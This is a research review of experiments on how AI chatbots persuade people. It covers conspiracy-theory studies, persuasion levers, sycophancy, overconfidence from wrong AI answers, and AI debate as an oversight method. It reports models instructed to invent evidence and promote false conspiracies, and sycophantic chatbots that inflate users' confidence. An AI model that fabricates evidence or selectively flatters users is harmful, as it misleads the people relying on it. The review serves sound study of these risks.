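A study that used only true claims would rate the two chatbots as equally good. That rating is nearly correct as long as the chatbots are usually right, because people then seldom hear them argue for false claims. But if someone set them up to mislead people, the first would do little damage and the second would do a lot.

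A truth advantage, meaning that an AI persuades people more effectively of true claims than of false ones, can come from people's good judgment or from the AI's behavior. People may notice that the arguments for a false claim are weaker, but the AI may also argue less forcefully for false claims or refuse to argue for them at all.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

The best-known experiments on AI and mistaken beliefs tested only whether AI could talk people out of such beliefs, not into them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. Some of them then had a three-round conversation of about eight minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory. A randomly chosen control group discussed something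 unrelated with the AI, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats.

Participants rated their belief from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7) and 12.3 points more in the second (10.1 to 14.7). The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and two months, and found no significant change in belief since the conversation.

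In June 2026 *Science* issued a warning about the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explained that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The effect itself still looks solid. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted in September cover 2,044 people and still show belief falling by about 20%. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

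GPT-4 Turbo always argued against the participant's conspiracy theory, and nearly all the theories were false. About 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control programme. Their belief did not fall significantly, but there were so few of them that the confidence interval runs from a 39-point drop to a 52-point rise.

A follow-up, *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025), varied the AI's instructions in an experiment with 1,297 people. The conversations stopped working only when the AI was told to persuade people without using counterevidence. People apparently responded to evidence, or at least to what looked like evidence.

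*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with 3,996 Americans, of whether AI can raise as well as lower belief in conspiracy theories. Participants named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief between 25 and 75, so it could rise or fall. They were then randomly assigned to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. The AI was allowed to invent evidence in every study except the third. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

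| AI | Fall in belief when it argued against the theory (T) | Rise when it argued for it (F) | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: GPT-4o without its safeguards (1,092 people) | 12.1 | 13.6 | −1.5 |
| Study 2: standard GPT-4o (814 people) | 12.9 | 11.9 | 1.0 |
| Study 3: GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate arguments (818 people) | 11.0 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Study 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 | −6.1 |
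| Study 4: Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 | 9.2 |
| Study 4: Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 | −2.4 |

In the first two studies, GPT-4o could raise people's belief in a conspiracy theory about as easily as lower it. Any advantage for the truth was too small to distinguish from zero, and OpenAI's standard safeguards made almost no difference.

Large shifts in belief were more common toward the truth, a difference that the averages don't show. In the first study, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The researchers noticed this only after seeing the data, but they found the same pattern in the fourth study. Good evidence may sometimes settle a question in a way that invented evidence can't.

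Participants did not seem to notice that the AI was misleading them. In the first study, they gave the AI that promoted the theory 6.15 out of 10 for telling them things they hadn't heard before, compared with 5.14 for the AI that argued against it. They also rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI rose slightly more after talking to it. One possible reason is that participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so an AI that argued against the theory was also challenging their judgment.

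As in the education trials, people's own reports are a poor guide to what they learned. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) asked users of a voting-advice chatbot whether they now understood the political landscape better, and the median answer was 5 out of 7. But people who used chatbots daily had more than twice the odds of reporting a larger gain than those who rarely or never used them, so the answers may partly reflect how much people like AI.

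After the misleading conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information, and a second AI rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about six points below its starting level. That is reassuring about the harm but weak evidence that people had weighed the arguments, because someone who always believes the last speaker would also have changed their mind twice.

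### Where a truth advantage came from

In the third study, the instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds but left the fall almost unchanged. Part of the reason is that GPT-4o didn't really argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as in the second study.

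The comparison was between separately recruited groups, and the third study's participants were about 11 years younger on average than the second's. But arguing against a theory had nearly the same effect in both studies, so a difference in how easily the groups were persuaded is unlikely to explain the result.

Even with the instruction, GPT-4o could still mislead people by picking out suspicious facts and leaving out the context that explained them. Belief in the theory rose by 5 to 12 points across the three GPT-4o studies, even in the quarter of each study's conversations with the most accurate claims.

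The fourth study tested four leading models of the time on 1,272 people. Judging by the confidence intervals, the gaps for Claude and Gemini in the table are each slightly more than twice their standard error. Both gaps may be real, but they point in opposite directions, so newer models did not have a consistent truth advantage.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the exception, as it tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of the conversations where it was instructed to and usually argued against it instead. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points in the group it was told to convince. That is a very large truth advantage, but it arose because GPT-5.2 usually refused to mislead people. It doesn't show that people would have resisted if GPT-5.2 had tried to mislead them.

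The evidence of caution was clearer in what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth study, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for it, that proportion rose by at most 8.8 points, which could be due to chance. People may want more evidence before publicly supporting a claim than before changing their rating of it on a slider.

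None of the four studies had a control group that talked about something else. In the 2024 control groups, belief fell by 1% to 3%. If belief drifts down by one point without any persuasion, T is one point too high and F one point too low, which makes the truth advantage look two points larger than it is. That wouldn't change the main findings. A bigger limitation is that almost all the theories were false, so a general readiness to doubt would also look like a truth advantage. Adding true theories that sound equally strange would distinguish general doubt from a real truth advantage.

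### More claims, fewer of them accurate

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a chatbot persuasive, which helps explain why false arguments can work as well as true ones. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, they report three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, run between December 2024 and May 2025. They had 19 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues. They then compared people's agreement with those positions, on a 100-point scale, with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

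Most of these positions were opinions about policy, so a truth advantage can't be calculated for them. But the researchers could check the models' factual claims.

The most effective instruction, to use facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the conversation to the person added only about 0.4 points.

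The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average condition moved people by 9.4 points and made about six claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

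The inaccurate claims may not be what persuaded people. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion across all the conditions once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 supporting facts in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones and starts adding inaccurate ones.

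The number of claims may also explain why AI can persuade better than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited how much it could write. Human persuaders who made more checkable claims were more persuasive.

The conspiracy experiments are consistent with this. Claude made fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini when promoting a conspiracy theory (41%, against 82% and 89%), but raised belief in it the most. With only three models, that could be a coincidence. Still, if people respond to many relevant-sounding facts and can't check them during the conversation, an AI that invents its facts should persuade them about as well as one that doesn't.

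### Chatbots against web search

People usually ask a chatbot about politics because they want to know something, and most chatbots are not designed to change their minds. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) studied this more ordinary situation. The study randomly assigned 1,147 UK adults to research two of four topics, such as immigration and climate change, with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine. Everyone rated their agreement with eight true and eight false statements before and after the research.

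Researching a topic raised belief in true statements and lowered belief in false ones, by about the same amount in both groups. Because the test included both kinds of statement, greater suspicion of all statements can't explain the improvement.

Whether chatbots are as good as search is less certain. In the researchers' statistical model, researching a topic widened the gap between true and false statements by 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of search changed that by 0.02 (95% credible interval −0.09 to 0.13). The chatbot's effect could therefore be anywhere from about a third smaller than that of search to about half larger. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.05 in either direction as negligible, but the interval extends well beyond that range.

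In a separate experiment with 1,711 people, GPT-4o was told either to defend a randomly chosen viewpoint or to sycophantically support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to what people learned. This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, but here GPT-4o was defending a view on a broad issue, and the test asked about particular facts that may never have come up. The analysis also combined people who heard arguments on opposite sides, so movements towards and away from the truth could have cancelled out.

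*AI chatbots and political learning*, by Taylor and Richey, reports two nationally representative US experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but not substantially more than people who used Google. An average can also hide differences between groups. Jaidka and Furniturewala warn in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News* that searching through a chatbot can widen gender gaps in political knowledge.

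### Should developers aim for a truth advantage?

Finnveden, who wrote the Forethought essay on AI and knowledge, argues that AI should become better at persuading people of true things relative to its ability to persuade them of anything. He doubts that this will happen by itself. Persuasion is easier to measure than accuracy, so developers may train for it and get an AI that can also persuade people of falsehoods. The effects may also compound, since people who are bad at finding things out will struggle to recognise better ways of doing so.

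Finnveden's main proposal draws on *scalable oversight*, which means helping people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. For example, an AI could break its argument into small steps, and a person could check a few of them. If that became normal, people could accept AI claims that came with such support and distrust the rest.

When Finnveden wrote the essay in August 2024, one evaluation suggested that models were already much better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. The 2026 experiments show that this advantage doesn't generally hold when a model will make things up. But they support Finnveden's view that developers can change it, since GPT-4o's truth advantage rose from 1.0 to 6.4 points when one instruction was added.

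Hackenburg and colleagues' results support the worry about incentives. When they had some open models give the reply that a second model predicted would be most persuasive, persuasion rose by 2.3 points and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points.

But a truth advantage that comes from a model's restraint protects only the people who use that model. Someone who wants to mislead the public can use a different one or remove its safeguards. Finnveden's proposal would be more robust because it is meant to make people harder to mislead, but none of these experiments tested it.

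Checking individual steps might also not be enough. An AI that misleads people with carefully chosen facts could pass every check, because the problem is what it left out. People would also need a way to find out what was missing.

### Other signs of understanding

A truth advantage describes the average effect of an AI's arguments. To find out whether Dana understands a subject better after a conversation, researchers need to test how well she can use what she heard.

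Finnveden proposed testing whether people's understanding transfers to related questions that the AI never discussed. This test could detect an AI that says only true things but still misleads people.

The conspiracy experiments show that a change in belief can spread to other topics whether or not it is an improvement, so such a test has to measure accuracy. In 2024, people who had talked to GPT-4 Turbo about one conspiracy theory also became less convinced of 15 others, by 3.05 points on average. But in 2026, conversations that promoted one theory raised belief in others.

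Researchers could also ask Dana to make the best case for the view she rejects, and have people who hold it judge whether she has put it fairly. Someone who has only accepted a conclusion will probably struggle to explain why anyone would disagree. But she could pass this test by repeating objections the AI gave her without having thought about them.

How someone responds to later evidence may be more revealing. Suppose she is 80% confident in a claim, then learns something that is four times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Her odds should fall from 4:1 to 1:1, leaving her 50% confident. If the new evidence is worthless, she should stay at 80%. Researchers could randomly give people strong or weak evidence, for or against the claim, and test whether those who had talked to an AI distinguished between these kinds of evidence better than a control group did. This would help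 separate understanding from stubbornness, where people ignore all the evidence, and from mere persuadability, where they move equally far in response to all of it.

The fourth conspiracy study came closest to this, because everyone had a second conversation with an AI that corrected any false claims in the first. Belief fell back among people who had heard arguments for the theory, but stayed lower among people who had heard arguments against it. Better understanding would produce this pattern, but people could also have produced it by agreeing with whatever the second AI said, since it presumably had much less to correct when the first had argued against the theory.

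Durability is the easiest of these signs to measure and to misread. Costello, Pennycook and Rand treat the two-month effect as a sign that people had seriously considered the arguments. That may be true, but false beliefs can last just as well, as participants' conspiracy theories had before the experiment.

Persuasion can also last when the AI was simply assigned a side to argue. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month. Fading doesn't prove a lack of understanding either, since people forget things they once understood.

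Measuring T and F again after a month would be more informative, because it would compare how long true and false persuasion last. That is hard to do ethically. In the 2026 conspiracy studies, the researchers corrected the false claims before participants left, so there was no misled group to follow up. Researchers could instead use claims that nobody would act on, such as which of two minor rivers is longer, and correct the false ones after the final test.

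## Do people know when an AI has misled them?

In the conspiracy experiments, people rated an AI highly even after it had argued for something false. They may still have had doubts, which are useful because someone who is wrong but unsure can look further.

Suppose Dana and Omar each judge 100 headlines, get 70 right, and look up any headline they are less than 80% sure about. Dana is less than 80% sure about 40 headlines, including all 30 she got wrong, so she looks them up and corrects her mistakes. Omar is 95% sure of every answer, so he looks up nothing and stays wrong about 30. If an AI raised Dana's accuracy to 80% but made her as sure as Omar, she would end up with 20 mistakes instead of none.

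Researchers therefore need to measure confidence as well as accuracy. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI raised people's scores by about three points, but they overestimated their scores by about four. AI users don't always overestimate their scores. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question test. People who had used AI underestimated their scores by 0.53 questions on average, and people who had not underestimated theirs by 0.93, a difference that could be due to chance.

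### Fewer people say "I don't know"

The effect on confidence is clearer when the AI is wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. A randomly chosen group could see answers from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that nearly always got these questions wrong.

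In some conditions of the last three experiments, participants earned $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

| Experiment | "I don't know" (no AI / AI) | Right answers (no AI / AI) |
|---|---|---|
| First (314 people) | 36% / 6% | – |
| Second (310) | 44% / 3% | – |
| Third (812), unpaid | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| Third, paid for accuracy | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
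| Fourth (843), unpaid | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| Fourth, paid for accuracy | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
| Fifth (853), unpaid | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
| Fifth, paid for accuracy | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

In the first four experiments, participants chose whether to ask for the AI's answer. In the fifth, the answer appeared automatically, like the AI summaries above search results, and the outcome was about the same.

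Across the unpaid conditions, people with the AI were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Some people with the AI must have given up an answer that they knew or could have worked out, because if the AI had only filled gaps in their knowledge, the group would have been right at least as often as the people without it.

Only the third experiment measured confidence. Without payment, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 in the group without AI and 75.9 in the group with it. With payment, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

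Paying people for accuracy helped somewhat. In the fourth experiment, people asked for the AI's answer on 4.5 of the six questions when their accuracy affected their pay, compared with 5.3 when it didn't. They were also right more often and said "I don't know" more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would increase "I don't know" answers less when AI was available, but the increase was similar whether or not it was available.

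Even so, people with the AI answered far too many questions. With these payments, it makes sense to answer only when you are more than 50% likely to be right. At the rates in the table, the average paid participant in the fourth experiment would have lost about 3 cents without the AI and about 36 cents with it.

### What can questions chosen to defeat the AI show?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people who stopped saying "I don't know" can't just have been delegating sensibly, because the AI's advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. If chatbots had usually given them good answers about films, they had a reason to trust this one. The bad outcome alone doesn't make their reliance inappropriate.

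The experiments do show that people often failed to notice when a fluent answer was wrong, and that seeing a fluent answer made them much more confident. Payment made people with the AI more accurate, even though it gave them no information about which answers were wrong. Some of them must have had knowledge or doubts that they ignored when nothing was at stake, unless they looked up the answers elsewhere. The researchers did not record whether they did.

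The experiments can't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, or whether it makes them less accurate overall. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the six questions, all three were wrong about which vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they often answered the others correctly.

In the unpaid part of the fourth experiment, people were right 28% of the time alone and 11% of the time with the AI. If they had been right 90% of the time whenever the AI was right, an AI that got roughly a fifth of the questions right would have left them as accurate as they were alone. A more accurate AI would have improved their accuracy, though they might still have been too confident about the questions the AI got wrong.

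How an answer sounds may also make people more or less confident. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) showed 304 people AI-written answers about facts and opinions. The researchers varied how much evidence each answer contained, then added phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "undoubtedly" without changing the content. Beliefs moved towards the AI's position by 10.6 points out of 100 when it hedged, 13.2 when it sounded certain and 15.6 when it used neither kind of phrase. More detailed answers also changed more minds.

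The AI was always right about the facts, so the experiment doesn't test whether people can tell when it is misleading them. But people responded to the phrases even though the phrases carried no information about accuracy. About 10% of the time, participants misread which side the AI supported.

### Do people learn to discount a bad adviser?

Someone who fails to notice an individual wrong answer might still learn over time that an AI is unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of them with an "advisor". In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer.

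In the first four conversations, the advisor always argued for the right answer with one group of participants and always for the wrong answer with another. Some experiments also had a group for which it was right half the time. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often people then switched to its answer.

| Fifth question | Advisor previously always right | Advisor previously always wrong |
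|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure about, with feedback (123 people in the experiment) | 95% | 61% |
| One they were unsure about, no feedback (128) | 90% | 89% |
| One they were sure about and had got right, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| One they were sure about and had got right, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Participants who did not see the correct answer after each conversation trusted an advisor that had been wrong four times about as much as one that had been right four times. (The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance.)

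The last two rows come from the third experiment, in which 203 people had conversations and the researchers randomly decided who got feedback. This is stronger evidence that feedback helps people learn whom to trust than Berger and colleagues' correlations.

However, feedback mostly taught people how often the advisor had been right, which didn't help them notice when a usually reliable advisor was wrong. In the third experiment, the final advice was always wrong, and people had been 95% sure of their own correct answers on average. After seeing confirmation that the advisor had been right four times, 67% gave up their answer, compared with 38% without that feedback. An AI with a good record may therefore be especially misleading when it is wrong.

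The design also made it unusually hard to learn which advisors were good without feedback. Each participant discussed four questions they had answered confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. An advisor who was always right would disagree with them on the two they got wrong, and one who was always wrong would disagree on the two they got right, so both would disagree twice. Participants could tell the advisors apart only by the quality of their arguments. In ordinary life, people may notice that a bad advisor keeps contradicting things they know well.

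Some participants noticed a problem with the always-wrong advisor. In the second experiment, which had no feedback, they rated it as incorrect more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally. In the first experiment, people who had seen the feedback gave the always-wrong advisor only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% still took its advice on the last question. Asking people whether they trust an AI may therefore make them look more cautious than they are. Participants were also about as likely to think the always-wrong advisor had made honest mistakes as to think someone had told it to mislead them.

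In a fourth experiment, adults recruited online got advice from GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. The first time the advisor disagreed with them, 83% switched to GPT-5's answer but 50% switched to a human's. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI and lose that trust when they see the AI fail.

In the pooled data from the four experiments, people's own confidence also gave them some protection. Among people who were 90% confident, the AI was about 17 percentage points more likely to get them to switch answers when it argued for the correct answer than when it argued for a wrong one. Among people who were 50% confident, the difference was only about one point. People who are sure of a correct answer are harder to talk out of it, but people often ask an AI about things they are unsure of. Confidence is also an unreliable guide, since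 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

These were short conversations in a single session, and nobody earned more for being right. An AI told to argue for a wrong answer may also defend it better than one that has made a mistake.

### How a chatbot can make someone surer without informing them

Participants in these experiments were more likely to end up agreeing with the AI when its first message flattered them. The researchers did not vary flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause. But many chatbots are *sycophantic*, meaning they tend to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, and such a chatbot can mislead people without saying anything false.

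Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* how this could happen even to someone who reasons perfectly from what they see. Suppose Dana is trying to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers and knows that 2-4-6 fits it. She gives a 60% chance to "even numbers that go up in twos" and a 40% chance to "any even numbers", which is the real rule. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a fifth of the sets that fit the real rule go up in twos.

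She tells a chatbot that she thinks the numbers go up in twos, and it offers 8-10-12 as another set that fits. If it picked this set at random from those that fit the hidden rule, a set that goes up in twos would be certain under her hypothesis and 20% likely under the other. By Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (1 / 0.2)
= (60 / 40) × 5
= 7.5 to 1

Her confidence rises from 60% to 88%. A second example of the same kind takes it to 97%, and a third to 99.5%, although her hypothesis is wrong.

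Dana's arithmetic is correct, but she has misunderstood where the examples come from. The chatbot chose them to fit what she said, so it would have shown her the same ones whichever rule was true. They are not evidence for either rule, and she should still be 60% confident. If the chatbot had picked examples at random, each one would have had an 80% chance of ruling out her hypothesis if it were wrong, and a wrong hypothesis would have had less than a 1% chance of surviving all three.

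Batista and Griffiths also prove that a population of such learners makes no progress on average. They assume that people propose each hypothesis in proportion to their credence in it, and that the chatbot picks a random example that fits the proposed hypothesis. In Dana's case, 60% of learners would propose "up in twos" and see a set that goes up in twos. The other 40% would propose "any even numbers", and a fifth of them would also see a set that goes up in twos. In total, 68% of learners would become 88% confident in "up in twos", and the other 32% would see a set that rules it out. The average credence in "up in twos" would be 0.68 × 88%, or 60%, the same as before.

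These beliefs would pass the martingale test, even though most of the learners have become surer of a false rule.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a chatbot that, in each round, gives whichever reply will most strengthen the opinion the user has just expressed, whatever that opinion is. A rational user who assumes the chatbot is impartial can still become nearly certain of something false.

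### Testing the argument

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction with 557 people and GPT-5.1-Chat. The hidden rule was again that all three numbers were even. Everyone started with 2-4-6 and saw two more sets from the chatbot. After each set, they stated a rule and rated how likely it was to be correct.

| How the chatbot chose the sets | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (out of 100) |
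|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked (no special instructions) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

GPT-5.1-Chat with no special instructions had much the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random sets found the rule five times as often. Most of them still didn't find it, but they became much less sure of their answers, so they would have had a reason to keep looking.

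The evidence that confirming examples stopped people from finding the rule is weaker than the evidence that they made people more confident. The difference in discovery between people shown sets that fit their rules and people shown sets that contradicted them could be due to chance (p = 0.143). The comparison between random sets and the chatbot's usual behaviour was exploratory, though the gap was large (p < 0.001). More people in the random group gave no final confidence rating, but not enough to explain a 62-point difference.

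Every group in the experiment had a chatbot. People often look for examples that fit their own guesses, so the participants might have done just as badly without one.

### A sycophantic chatbot that helped

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a comparison without AI, and its result was more reassuring. In March 2026, 1,510 US adults each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, dividing savings between investments or deciding how much money to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. On some tasks they then decided straight away, and on others they talked to GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o for up to four minutes before deciding.

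The chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the points it raised supported the person's initial leaning. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected such a chatbot to push people further towards the side they already favoured. Instead, it reduced the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth.

Smaller gaps don't prove that people decided better, because everyone could have moved towards a bad choice. But on the seven tasks with objectively correct answers, the chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations and made them 0.14 standard deviations more certain.

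The two experiments differ in what the chatbot could contribute. In the number game, people depended on it for new evidence, and examples that fitted their rule could never show that the rule was too narrow. In the decision tasks, people already had a full description of the problem, but the chatbot could help with a calculation or mention something they had overlooked. Of the points it raised, 38% went against their leaning. Even a little unselected evidence can help a lot. If a chatbot picked one of Dana's three examples at random rather than to fit her rule, she would have an 80% chance of seeing that the rule was wrong.

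The comparison groups also differed. Batista and Griffiths compared an ordinary chatbot with one that supplied random evidence, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. Both results can be true if a sycophantic chatbot is better than no help but worse than an impartial chatbot.

Conlon and Schwardmann tested part of this by telling some of the chatbots to make people feel confident about their leaning. The share of supportive points rose to 77%, and the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions was about the same as without a chatbot. On the objective tasks, this version tended to reduce errors less than the ordinary one, but it increased certainty more. They caution that sycophancy may do more harm on subjects tied to people's identity, which their tasks mostly avoided.

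Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale. Some may have noticed that it helped them less, but a difference that small would hardly discourage anyone from using it.

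## Do debate and deliberation with AI lead people to better judgments?

A chatbot that argues for only one side, or offers only examples that fit what someone already thinks, can make people more confident without making them more accurate. One possible remedy is to have a second AI argue the other side and then let people decide. Another is to have people discuss the question among themselves, with an AI mediating, before they decide.

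### Two AIs and a judge

In a typical *debate*, two copies of the same AI argue for opposite answers to a question over several rounds, and a judge decides which answer is right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, trace the idea to a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If one debater invents a statistic, the other can point this out, so the judge can reach the right answer without being an expert. But judges may favour the side that fits what they already believe, and a debater could learn to exploit that.

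Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. They assign the answer at random, so the AI argues for the correct one about half the time.

Early results depended on what the debaters knew. In experiments by Khan and colleagues (2024), AI debaters argued about a text that the judge couldn't see. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that human judges in those experiments reached up to 88% accuracy. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges and found that debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. Some of the benefit in Khan and colleagues' experiments may therefore have come from debaters passing on information that the judge lacked.

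### Debating what people already believe

Rahman and colleagues tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have firm opinions. They recruited 68 people in the US, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged claims such as whether homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones, first alone and then after GPT-4o played either two debaters or one consultant.

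People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, while it went from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions. Final Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, though answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. People with mainstream views were 15 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics the difference was about five points, which could be chance.

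In the consultancy results, when the consultant argued against someone's first answer, the person switched 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% if it was wrong. This truth advantage didn't raise accuracy because most first answers were correct, so the consultant argued against 140 right answers and 83 wrong ones. People abandoned about 71 of the right answers and 62 of the wrong ones.

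The comparison also depends on how often the consultant is right. People ended up with the correct answer in 84% of the sessions where it argued for the truth and 37% of those where it argued for a falsehood. If it is right in a share r of sessions, then

accuracy after consultancy = 84r + 37(1 − r)

In the experiment, the consultant was right 49% of the time (r = 0.49), which gives 60% accuracy for the people it advised. If people responded the same way to a more reliable consultant, they would do better with it than with a debate once it was right more than about 70% of the time. With a consultant that was right 80% of the time, their accuracy would be about 75%. Debate therefore looks most useful when people have no good reason to expect the AI to be right, for instance because someone may have set it up to mislead them.

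### When the AI is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who knew that their AI was usually right but sometimes wrong. In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four hard two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. They answered alone, then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four.

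People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model, but the model alone was right 75% of the time (p = 0.007 for the difference). This is augmentation without synergy, meaning that the model helped people, but they would have done better by accepting its answers.

In the 192 cases where GPT-3.5's answer was wrong, people reached the right one 72 times. But they also reached a wrong answer in about 103 of the 576 cases where the model was right, which more than cancelled out the gain. In 20 of the 72 successes, GPT-3.5 had argued for the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40, people had caught it contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. Looking for contradictions won't help people catch a mistake that a model makes every time.

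Half the participants read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation, much like a one-round debate. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but their improvement was not significantly larger. In an exploratory analysis, they were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, which fits the idea that debate mainly protects people against a bad adviser.

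In the second study, people had more time and could check the AI's claims. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each one, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also got GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them. Another ten people, who were not randomly assigned, researched the questions without AI and averaged 73%. Two of the ten outscored all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers.

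Researching the questions online made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what one already believes. That is plausible, but people may also have become more confident because the web pages that were easiest to find supported the wrong answer. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign some people to research the same questions before seeing the AI's answer.

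Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment with more encouraging results, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, conversations that led to a right answer averaged 4.5 turns, and those that led to a wrong one averaged 5.6. In a replication the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If people had succeeded by cross-examining the model, one might expect longer conversations to produce better answers, not worse ones.

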